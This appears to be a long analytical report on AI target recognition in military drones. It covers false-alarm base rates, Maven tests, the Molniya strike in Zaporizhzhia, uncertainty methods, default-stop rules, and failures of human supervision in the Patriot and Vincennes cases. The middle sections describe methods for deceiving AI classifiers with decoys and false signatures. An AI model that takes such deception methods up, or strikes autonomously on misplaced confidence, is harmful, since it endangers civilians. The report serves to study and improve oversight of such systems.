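| Share of alerts that are right | 27% | 7.5% |

False alarms outnumber correct detections because non-military objects outnumber military ones 49 to 1. A seller could truthfully call the clear-weather version 95 percent accurate, since it sorts 949 of the 1,000 objects correctly. Software that never raised an alarm would be 98 percent accurate, yet it would miss every military object.

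The result also depends on where the drone searches. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 objects are military, as they might be on a road near the front that civilians have left. With the same software, 95 percent of alerts would be right in clear conditions and 80 percent in poor ones. The people who choose the search area therefore strongly influence how many mistakes the software makes. If spoofing gives the drone a false position and sends it to a town instead of the front-line road, most of its alerts may be wrong even though its camera works perfectly.

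If the software had to flag an object twice and the two looks were independent, false alarms in clear conditions would fall from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. In the first area, 87 percent of alerts would be right. The software would still find 81 percent of the military vehicles. But a second picture of the same van from the same camera will often produce the same mistake, so a different kind of sensor, or a person, makes a more independent check.

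### What the tests say

Nordot summarises a comparison of soldiers and Project Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024. The soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven's rate was about 60 percent, and 30 percent in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes the system's use in live-fire exercises and against real targets in the Red Sea and elsewhere.

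One would expect the drop in snow, given poor contrast and distribution shift. Judging how much worse Maven was than people in winter would also require the soldiers' score in snow.

A commander needs to know software's false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate. In the area with 20 military vehicles, software with Maven's 60 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate would be right in 20 percent of its alerts. Raising detection to the soldiers' 84 percent would increase that only to 26 percent, while keeping detection at 60 percent and cutting false alarms to 1 percent would increase it to 55 percent. When targets are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate, but developers seldom advertise it.

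Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists computer-vision detections as one of six basic capabilities, alongside target management and planning. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of the project, now describes in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* models that "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". That would be a big improvement on the earlier 60 percent against 84. But the agency is describing its own product, and the human benchmark could be an analyst with a sharp satellite image or a tired one with noisy video.

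Other reported gains are in speed. The agency's director said that the delay in producing detections had improved by 80 percent in a year, according to The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that Army leaders want units to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour, which works out to one every 3.6 seconds. Software that finds more targets per hour also produces more false ones unless its error rate falls.

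Published figures on Ukrainian targeting software also omit error rates. ZIR, which is developing a drone to find and attack targets by itself, told CSIS that its software locks on from 1 kilometre away and is precise to about 90 centimetres. It can recognise infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. A buyer would want to know how often it labels a minivan as an army truck, and in what weather.

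No army seems to have published a controlled test from 2025 or 2026 that gives both detection and false-alarm rates in fog, in snow or against decoys. Computer vision has improved since the 2021 and 2024 results, so they are too old to predict how today's software would score, but they are still useful examples of how far performance can fall when conditions change.

### Decoys

A decoy is an object an army builds to deceive an enemy's sensors or the people who interpret their data. Land decoys include inflatable armoured vehicles and dummy artillery, according to Finabel (2025), a European organisation for cooperation between armies.

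Decoys reduce the share of correct alerts most where that share would otherwise be high. On the front-line road with 500 military vehicles, 95 percent of alerts were correct when the pictures were clear. If the enemy adds 500 inflatable tanks and the software flags them as often as real ones, the share falls to 49 percent. In the area with 20 military vehicles, adding 20 inflatable tanks lowers it only from 27 to 21 percent, because most alerts were already wrong.

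Russia flies decoy drones to wear out Ukraine's air defences. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, unarmed drones that fly among armed ones. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly and makes the light decoy look like an armed Shahed or Geran drone on radar. According to news reports, half of the drones in these attacks have been decoys.

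The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who can't tell decoys from real weapons soon runs short of missiles. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, so firing three at a $10,000 decoy still costs less than the decoy. Cheap interceptors make recognition less important because defenders can afford to shoot at everything. Shooting at everything wouldn't work against vehicles on a road, where a wrong shot may kill civilians.

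Maurin wants armies to aim deception at the whole automated chain of sensors, classifiers and decisions, as well as at enemy commanders. The idea grew out of fighting at Pokrovsk, where in January 2025 Maurin made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in a trench that Russian troops might already have taken. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed person coming out of a bunker to check the trench, which revealed who held the position.

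That trick worked on people, but Maurin calls its effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin also has a business interest in the proposal as the founder of Fog Defence, which develops decoys. Maurin acknowledges that a new false signature may deceive a classifier at first, but that once the enemy has confirmed examples, it can train the classifier to reject them. Maurin suggests that even a failed decoy could use up analysts' attention or computing time, though this is also untested.

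*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's armed forces teach troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed bad data to an opponent's systems. It also reports that Chinese leaders drill their own teams to notice when their machines are wrong. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) adds that generative AI can create false radar, sound and heat signatures for other machines to process. Neither source measures how well these methods work.

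Retraining software to resist deception depends on knowing which examples are real. Geist and Blumenthal made this point in a 2019 essay for War on the Rocks, and suggested that an army could add signs of fakery to its genuine signals so that the enemy can't collect clean examples of them. A tank crew could similarly make a real tank look like an inflatable one. If the software had learned to ignore everything that looks like a decoy, it would ignore the tank too.

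### Whether software detects decoys better than people

CSIS's study reports that inflatable tanks and camouflage confuse both recognition algorithms and human operators. But it also finds that AI "counters decoys and camouflage, which can deceive the human eye", because software can detect small differences that people miss.

There are good reasons to expect software to have an advantage over people: it processes the ten-thousandth picture as thoroughly as the first, and it can use information that is hard for a person to read from ordinary video, such as exact temperatures. Skydio's X10D drone has a thermal camera that helps operators judge whether someone has used a vehicle recently. Thermal data can also help expose an inflatable tank, which has no warm engine. However, a real tank that has stood all night is also cold, and a decoy can contain a heater.

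The two findings are compatible if software does well on decoys like those in its training data and badly on new ones. An analyst looking at a new decoy tank might notice that no tracks lead to it or that it hasn't moved for a week. Software could learn to use such clues, but CSIS found that the systems in use on Ukrainian battlefields were still limited to basic recognition and tracking. CSIS's claim about decoys therefore describes what the technology can do more than what most drones did at the time of its interviews.

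The claim that software recognises targets better than people do is plausible for familiar decoys, but there is little reason to believe it yet for new ones. A fair test would show people and software the same mixture of real vehicles, known decoys and new decoys, and count both the real vehicles each rejected and the decoys each accepted as real.

### The drone at the petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Seven weeks later, Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times that the drone had no human pilot (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

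Kramer's account comes from drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and a forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. They concluded that people had programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to that petrol station. Close to the station, its software selected an exact target, "most likely propane tanks". The drone failed to get around a building and exploded against a wall before reaching its target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

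The evidence is strongest for the hardware. Reporters photographed minicomputers inside two other Molniya drones, and the American chipmaker Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were its Jetson Orin model. These cost a few hundred dollars and are common in robotics. A drone could use one just to navigate, so finding one doesn't prove that the software selected targets.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) also reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that the fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. This is strong evidence against radio control, but it is also consistent with drones controlled through fibre-optic cables or flying to stored coordinates. The computer's contents are stronger evidence of autonomous targeting. Ukrainian officials said the data were unencrypted and included terrain images for navigation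 and code showing which kinds of objects the drone was meant to attack. Only the officials' description of the code is public. Meduza also notes that The New York Times did not show wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Several news organisations repeated the story, including Semafor in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), but they relied on The New York Times and so don't confirm it independently. A report published three days before the strike by DSnews, a Ukrainian news site, is more useful. It carried a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. Beskrestnov is also on Ukraine's side, but his earlier warning makes it unlikely that officials invented the explanation after the deaths.

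Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Russia was very likely testing drones that select targets, and this was probably one of them. It is much less certain what the software selected in the last seconds.

Ruberry describes the deaths as happening "without a human in the loop". That is right if the target was a propane tank, which the software picked, but if it was the petrol station, people had selected it before launch. The three died because the drone crashed on its way to something else, and the published evidence doesn't suggest that the software mistook anyone for a target. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, said the drone's makers had trained it "in virtual reality". Artificial scenes may have prepared it badly for the buildings around a real petrol station, but nobody has established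 why it hit the wall.

### Recognising an object and judging that it may be attacked

The software in Zaporizhzhia may have recognised the propane tanks correctly, but that wouldn't have made them a proper target. A propane tank at a petrol station looks much like one at an army depot, and a truck full of ammunition can look exactly like a truck full of flour. Whether an attack is justified depends on what the object is for, who is nearby and what the attack would achieve, much of which an image doesn't show. The law of war adds rules for cases of doubt.

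Even perfect recognition would not solve this problem. Suppose software finds all 20 military vehicles among the 1,000 objects and raises no false alarms, but four of the vehicles are carrying wounded soldiers or standing beside occupied flats. A drone that attacked every vehicle it recognised would be wrong one time in five. In Zaporizhzhia, better recognition and steering would have made the drone more likely to hit the tanks, which might have killed more people.

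Recognition can also help prevent harm. Some experts told Kramer that armies should eventually have to put AI in their weapons, because a bomb or shell falls without detecting what is below. Software that recognises people and civilian cars could break off an attack when they appear near the target. This would be an advantage over artillery, but somebody has to decide to program the weapon that way. The Ukrainian account of the Molniya mentions a list of objects to attack but no such check.

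Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they always leave the final decision to a human operator, partly to protect civilians, according to Air Force Times. But an operator can only use the information that reaches them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, describes how the US military missed a note identifying one building as a school. The building was struck, and US investigators considered American forces likely responsible. The error came more from ageing databases than from poor images, and having people in the process did not prevent it.

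Some targeting experts would like software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a person to review. A drone could store such a map and use it without a radio link. The map could show a petrol station or a school, but not who was there at the time.

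## Whether a machine can tell when its data are unreliable

Recognition mistakes would do less harm if the software could detect when it was likely to be wrong, because a drone could then hold fire. The US Air Force program that was right 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence couldn't have detected its likely mistakes. Engineers have better methods, but these work best on the kinds of bad data they expected.

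### Noise and ignorance

Fog can blur a vehicle so much that the picture doesn't contain enough information to tell a truck from a tractor, and more training can't recover what is missing. Engineers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data. The software can also fail on a sharp picture of something that was missing from the training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. More training pictures would reduce it, but a better camera wouldn't. Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Confidence*, warn that the two can interact, because sensor noise can produce false features that cause the model to make further errors.

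The usual confidence score is a poor measure of ignorance. A typical classifier calculates a raw score *z* for each category it knows, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 percent. For a classifier that knows only trucks, tanks and cars,

*p*(truck) = e^*z*(truck) / (e^*z*(truck) + e^*z*(tank) + e^*z*(car)).

A classifier might give a combine harvester scores of 6 for truck, 2 for tank and 1 for car, which the softmax formula converts to 98 percent confidence in "truck". That figure means only that the harvester looks much more like a truck than like a tank or a car, because the classifier has no category for anything else. An unfamiliar object can even score higher than a real truck if it has more of the features the model associates with trucks. If all three of the harvester's scores doubled, the confidence would rise above 99.9 percent.

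### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the vehicles it labels with 98 percent confidence, about 98 in 100 should be labelled correctly. If the system still reports 98 percent in fog but is right only 80 percent of the time, a commander who relied on that number would expect two wrong strikes in 100, but 20 would be wrong.

Engineers can correct overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a method called temperature scaling. Dividing the scores above by 2 lowers the confidence from 98 to 82 percent, which is about how often the system is right in the fog. But on a clear day, the same correction would make the system report 82 percent when it was right 98 percent of the time. The best constant depends on the weather, but engineers choose it before the flight. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video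 Question Answering* (2026) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which such corrections fell short once the data had changed. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) adds that rescaling can't create information that the scores lack.

Calibration alone is also not enough to show which answers are wrong. Software that reported 80 percent confidence for every vehicle in the fog, and was right 80 percent of the time, would be perfectly calibrated but would give no clue about which fifth of its answers were wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes a milder version of this problem in software that looks for drones with an ordinary camera and a thermal one. The software's confidence was off by less than 6 percentage points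 on average, which is good. But when a well-placed detection and a badly placed one were compared at random, the bad one had the higher uncertainty only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A different measure, based on how precisely the software could place the box around the drone, reached 74 percent.

### What a mistake costs

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't settle whether to strike. As in the earlier calculation of harm and benefit, that also depends on the cost of a wrong strike, C_wrong, and the cost of a missed target, C_missed. If *p* is the probability that the target is genuine, the drone should strike only if

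*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed).

With costs of 50 and 1 the threshold is 50/51, or about 98 percent.

Software can also have a third choice, abstention. It can put off the decision by circling for another look or asking a person. Abstention has its own cost, since the target may escape and the battery runs down. With the same costs of 50 and 1, and assuming for simplicity that waiting always produces the right answer in the end, the cheapest choices on average are:

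| Cost of waiting | Pass over the target if *p* is | Wait or ask if *p* is | Strike if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 50% | 50–99% | above 99% |
| 0.9 | below 90% | 90–98.2% | above 98.2% |
| 1 or more | below 98% | never | above 98% |

Asking a person is useful over a wide range when the penalty for asking is small, but is never useful once that penalty is about as large as the one for missing the target. People also make mistakes, so asking them is less valuable than the table implies.

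People have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and this is where human judgement enters the software. Ideally a commander makes that decision with legal advice and understands how it will affect what the software does. But an engineer can also make it by accident. A program that strikes whenever its confidence exceeds 50 percent gives equal weight to killing the wrong people and missing a target, even if nobody on the project would agree with that. Kumar and colleagues set their abstention threshold to maximise the difference between the share of bad predictions it catches and the share of good ones it rejects. That is reasonable for comparing methods in a laboratory, but it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

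### The main methods and what they assume

An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately for the same task. If the models disagree about a picture, the picture is probably noisy or unfamiliar. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) compared methods on increasingly corrupted images. Ensembles did better than nearly every other method, as did dropout, which repeats the calculation with random parts of one network switched off. *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020) tested methods on 16 kinds of corruption at five levels. Ensembles did best, but no method's range of possible answers widened enough to keep including the right one 95 percent of the time. An ensemble comes with no guarantee, because it depends on the models making different mistakes, and a decoy that fools one of them may fool all of them if they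 learned from the same pictures.

Conformal prediction does guarantee that a list of possible labels will include the right one at least, say, 95 percent of the time, however bad the model is, although a bad model produces longer lists. Engineers set aside some labelled pictures and record what probability the model gave to the right label in each. They then find a cut-off that the right label passed in 95 percent of cases. On a new picture, the software lists every label above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 10 percent and the model gives truck 70 percent, tractor 25 and tank 5, the list is "truck or tractor", and a cautious drone would hold fire.

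The guarantee applies only if the new pictures come from the same source as the ones the engineers set aside. Electronic warfare breaks this condition, for example by pushing a drone off course over terrain that nobody filmed. The guarantee can then fail badly. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested the method on tables of data that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed. The method was set to include the right answer 90 percent of the time and came close in validation. After the change, it included the right answer between 12 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the task.

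The guarantee also holds only on average. In the National Academies' workshop report *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), a speaker named Roth pointed out that a group making up less than 5 percent of cases could have no protection. If 3 percent of the vehicles on a road are ambulances, software could misidentify every one and still meet the 95 percent guarantee.

One reply is to plan for the change. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows how to keep the guarantee for a class of changes if engineers specify that class in advance. This could work for fog, because an army can collect pictures in fog. It would help much less against an opponent, who will look for a change outside the class. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a primer from a Georgetown University research centre, makes the same distinction between changes that engineers can foresee, which are fairly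 easy to manage, and those they cannot.

Another method is to detect unfamiliar inputs. The software compares a new picture with its training pictures and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. This can miss a good decoy or a spoofed position, because both look ordinary. The alarms can also be too indiscriminate to be useful. In the COVID-19 study, the detectors registered a change in every task, but couldn't distinguish the tasks where the guarantee had collapsed from those where it had held. A drone with a detector like that might turn back when it first encountered snow, even if the snow didn't affect its accuracy. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that recognises targets in radar images, still listed this kind of detection as future work.

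Software can also compare sensors. Suttorp and colleagues divide each camera's output between two answers and "don't know". For an inflatable tank, the ordinary camera might give 90 percent to "tank" and the thermal camera 90 percent to "no tank", each leaving 10 percent for "don't know". Plain averaging would give each answer 45 percent and leave "don't know" at 10 percent, despite the contradiction. Their rule treats the conflict as doubt and, in its simplest form, raises "don't know" to 83 percent. This is the right response, but their experiment couldn't show that it helps. A drone was present in at least 94 percent of the frames, the two cameras hardly ever contradicted each other, and the rule made no measurable difference. Comparing sensors also requires them to cover the same area. In *SCORE* (2026), a system for flying in enclosed spaces with poor visibility, two or more sensors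 covered the same spot in only 0.5 to 5 percent of the zone that mattered.

Learning to defer is a method in which software learns from past missions when a person's help is worth having. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains robots to ask only when they are stuck and a person is likely to be useful, because human intervention has sometimes been unnecessary or made things worse. The method offers no guarantee and assumes that someone can answer.

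### Recent tests

None of the following tests involved a weapon, but several used the kinds of pictures a drone would see. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested software that finds missing people in drone photographs. The two high-school researchers took three different detectors and two sets of photographs, added nine kinds of simulated smoke, rain, glare, darkness and similar problems, and published their code. They set each detector's confidence threshold on clear pictures and then left it alone, as a crew would have to during a flight. Darkness did the most damage. On 862 test images containing 1,097 people, the detectors found these shares:

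| Detector | Clear picture | 33% of the light | 13% of the light | 4.5% of the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 88% | 42% | 8% | 0% |
| RT-DETR | 89% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| YOLOv11 | 89% | 18% | 1% | 0% |

The darkest simulated level corresponds to dim dusk, not night. Lowering the confidence threshold would not have restored the detectors' performance, because a measure covering all thresholds also collapsed. On 300 real night photographs, YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people. The photographs showed city streets rather than the rescue scenes it had trained on, so darkness probably wasn't the only cause. Extra training on darkened pictures raised the detectors' scores at the darkest simulated level to between 6 and 19 percent, but YOLOv11 still found only 4 people in the real night photographs.

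Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this failure silent. A detector that fails to detect people in the dark gives the same output as one pointed at an empty field, so there is no low confidence score to warn anyone. When a drone uses the detector to find targets, this failure makes it miss them. Some experts hope drones will use detectors to recognise civilians and break off attacks, but in that case the same failure lets the attack go ahead.

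If a detector often misses objects, its failure to find any is weak evidence that none are there. In *Evidence of Absence* (2026), a vehicle detector's miss rate rose from 4 percent on clean frames to 97 percent under the heaviest noise. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that civilians are near a target, and a detector that never raises false alarms finds none. With a miss rate of 4 percent, the chance that civilians are there falls to about 2 percent. With a miss rate of 97 percent, it falls only to about 29 percent.

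Other tests were more encouraging. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), an ordinary drone detector's confidence fell as simulated fog thickened, and beyond a moderate level of fog the detector made no confident correct detections. Confidence should fall in fog, but the share of false detections also rose. A version trained on foggy images kept many of its confident correct detections and made fewer false detections.

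Kumar and colleagues tested abstention on standard collections of everyday photographs and 3D shapes, with simulated rain, fog, snow and blur. Their software declined to answer in 13.5 percent of cases under mild conditions and 63.4 percent under severe ones. This is good evidence that software can decline more often as its data get worse, at least in conditions the researchers anticipated. However, a drone that declined almost two thirds of its decisions would need somebody else to make them.

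*Co-GLANCE* (2026) comes closer to a drone's task. Its system finds people in aerial images and gives a single answer only when it can guarantee being right at least 80 percent of the time. It did this in 31.6 percent of cases and was right in 81.6 percent of them, so the guarantee held. In the rest it produced a list of possibilities and sent a robot for another look. An 80 percent guarantee may be enough for a search team, but a strike with costs of 50 and 1 requires 98 percent, and the software would then answer even fewer cases by itself.

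Sometimes a simple instrument works better than any of these methods. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a drone can measure the light around it, so it could switch off a detector that is useless at dusk without relying on the detector's own confidence. Similarly, for navigation, *DroneDiffusion* (2026) gives the route planner a map of the parts of the image that glare, glass or reflections have probably spoiled. Both remedies work only for problems that somebody has anticipated. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, expects that some failures of military autonomous systems will be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

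### Doubt and lost contact

Abstention is most useful if a person can take over the decision. *FlyKites* (2025), which plans how groups of robots can get help from an operator, requires an unbroken chain of radio links between the robot and the operator for as long as the help lasts. It notes that related work often assumes this chain is available, which is not a safe assumption under electronic warfare.

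The conditions that make a machine uncertain often also cut its link to its operator. A drone that descends behind a building loses both its link and its view of the road. An army that protects valuable equipment with jammers is also likely to hide it under nets and put decoys around it. Fog is an exception because it can obscure a camera's view while hardly affecting the radio. Referring the decision to a person then works well if that person has a better source than the same foggy picture.

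Asking a person for help can be much less useful than average figures suggest if the software tends to have low confidence when the link is down. Suppose that in 1,000 approaches to a target, the link is down in 200 and the software has low confidence and requests help in 200. If requests were equally likely with and without a link, a person could answer 160 of them. But if 120 of the requests occur when the link is down, a person could answer only 80, half as many, even though the overall rates of link failure and low confidence are the same.

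### Stopping by default

An obvious reply is that the drone should not strike if it is unsure and can't reach anyone. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) already contains a rule of this kind. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input", and without a link it can only terminate.

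The directive also allows for the drawbacks of stopping. It lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but says that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". It requires the risk of unintended engagements to be acceptable but sets no numerical limit. Paul Scharre, in his annotations for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), noted that testing now had to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon would work as intended, where the directive's previous version had said "ensure".

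The requirement may change again, because a White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the review as a chance to tighten the directive's definitions. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

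The consequences of stopping depend on the mission. An FPV drone that breaks off will probably crash, which wastes about $500 and leaves the target free to kill someone later. A ground vehicle that halts may be captured. The enemy can also exploit the rule, because if drones give up whenever they lose contact, every jammer protects targets again, which is Swope's objection to depending on a link. These drawbacks are smaller if the rule only prevents the drone from choosing a new target and lets it finish an attack on one that a person has already picked.

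For some weapons, stopping is the wrong default. An interceptor that fires at something harmless may waste only itself, while an attack drone it misses may hit a block of flats. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrong shot, the interceptor should fire at anything with more than about a 5 percent chance of being a real attacker. If a wrong shot is instead 50 times as bad as a miss, as it might be for a drone that hunts trucks, the drone should hold fire unless the chance that its target is real is at least about 98 percent.

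A default rule also requires less of the software than a good confidence score does. If tests show that a drone choosing its own targets is right 80 percent of the time in fog after losing its link, a commander who needs 98 percent can forbid it to strike in those conditions. The drone then only has to detect the fog and the lost link, which is much easier than working out which fifth of its choices are wrong. But it has no comparable way to detect a new kind of decoy or a carefully spoofed position, so the rule would not stop it from striking when its confidence score is most misleading.

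## What human supervision adds, and where it fails

A human supervisor can sometimes catch a software mistake even when the software reports high confidence. To do this, the supervisor usually needs information the software lacks, and must have the time and authority to act on it. In several well-documented accidents, automated weapons hit the wrong target despite human supervision.

### When a second look is worth having

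If a person has to approve every strike, the share of proposed strikes that go ahead wrongly is

share of proposals that are wrong × share of wrong proposals that the person approves.

Suppose software is wrong about 20 percent of the vehicles it proposes as targets. If a reviewer approves one in five of these mistakes, wrong strikes fall to 4 percent of proposals, but if the reviewer approves nine in ten, they fall only to 18 percent. The army can truthfully say in both cases that a person approved every strike.

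When software misidentifies a vehicle, two equally careful reviewers may have different information with which to check it. One may have video from another drone, or a radio call from infantry who can see the road. The other may have only the blurred picture that misled the software, with a box already drawn around the vehicle and the label "army truck".

Even with the same picture, a person may notice something that the software wasn't built to look for. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of an enemy soldier bathing or enjoying the sunshine, whom software may correctly identify as a lawful target but a person might hesitate to shoot. They argue that nobody can write this sensitivity down as rules, because engineers would probably have programmed it already if they could. That argument is weak against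 machine learning, which picks up patterns that nobody wrote down. It is harder to answer when the software never receives the relevant fact, such as that a ceasefire began an hour ago.

Noticing a problem is also useless unless the person can stop the strike and feels free to do so.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence system, has a mode in which it fires at incoming missiles unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

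The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, because the Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler check.

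The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. A person decided to fire, but nearly everything the crew knew about the Tornado came from the system that had misclassified it. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

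After this accident, commanders had crews put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* how that safeguard failed. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. While searching for the missile, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18.

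The standby rule gave people a real veto, but the command that prepared the launchers also removed that veto. The Army later separated the two functions. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the change, a feature called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages.

Both accidents involved the kinds of problems that electronic warfare is meant to cause. One crew was cut off from people who might have had better information, and the other received a false signal.

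### Rare errors and a crowded sky

American Patriot units fired at 11 apparent targets in the campaign, and two of them, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. Even so, the system rarely mistook aircraft for missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign, so Patriot units shot down about one in 20,500. The share of wrong engagements was high because there were only nine enemy missiles to shoot at.

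The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended more operator control. In a heavy attack of 900 missiles, with the same error rate and number of friendly flights, the two wrong engagements would have been about 0.2 percent of all engagements.

The Army had reason to expect trouble. After reports of near misses in the first Gulf War, Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. The Army nevertheless reduced its crews' training and experience. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had atrophied.

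An Army general described the supervisor's job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert when almost nothing happens. People who don't practise a task because a machine does it also take longer to understand what is going on when they have to step in. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

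### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The basic data in Aegis, the ship's combat system, were right. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the crew believed it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the official investigation found that they had misread the Aegis data.

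The shooting down of an airliner by USS Vincennes is the standard example of a person overruling a machine that was right, though the machine contributed to the confusion. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asked for an update on track number 4474 and was told, correctly, that it was descending at 450 knots. But Aegis had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet and was now tracking the airliner as 4131. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that software choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to the accidents with both Vincennes and Patriot, which implies that blaming only the operators misses much of the cause.

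Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, correctly concluded that the airliner was civilian because it was gradually climbing and gave off none of the radar emissions of an F-14 fighter. But he assumed that Aegis, whose display he couldn't see, gave Vincennes a better picture than his own, so he didn't pass on his assessment.

The Vincennes case is good evidence against assuming that a person makes a weapon safer. It is weaker evidence for removing the person, since software that followed the aircraft's true path could still have fired if its rules were too broad, as they were in the Tornado shootdown.

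### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and were told that it came from either an AI system or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer.

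People who knew a little about AI followed its advice most often. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Switching wasn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. But the result suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make novices more willing to rely on it without making them better at spotting its errors.

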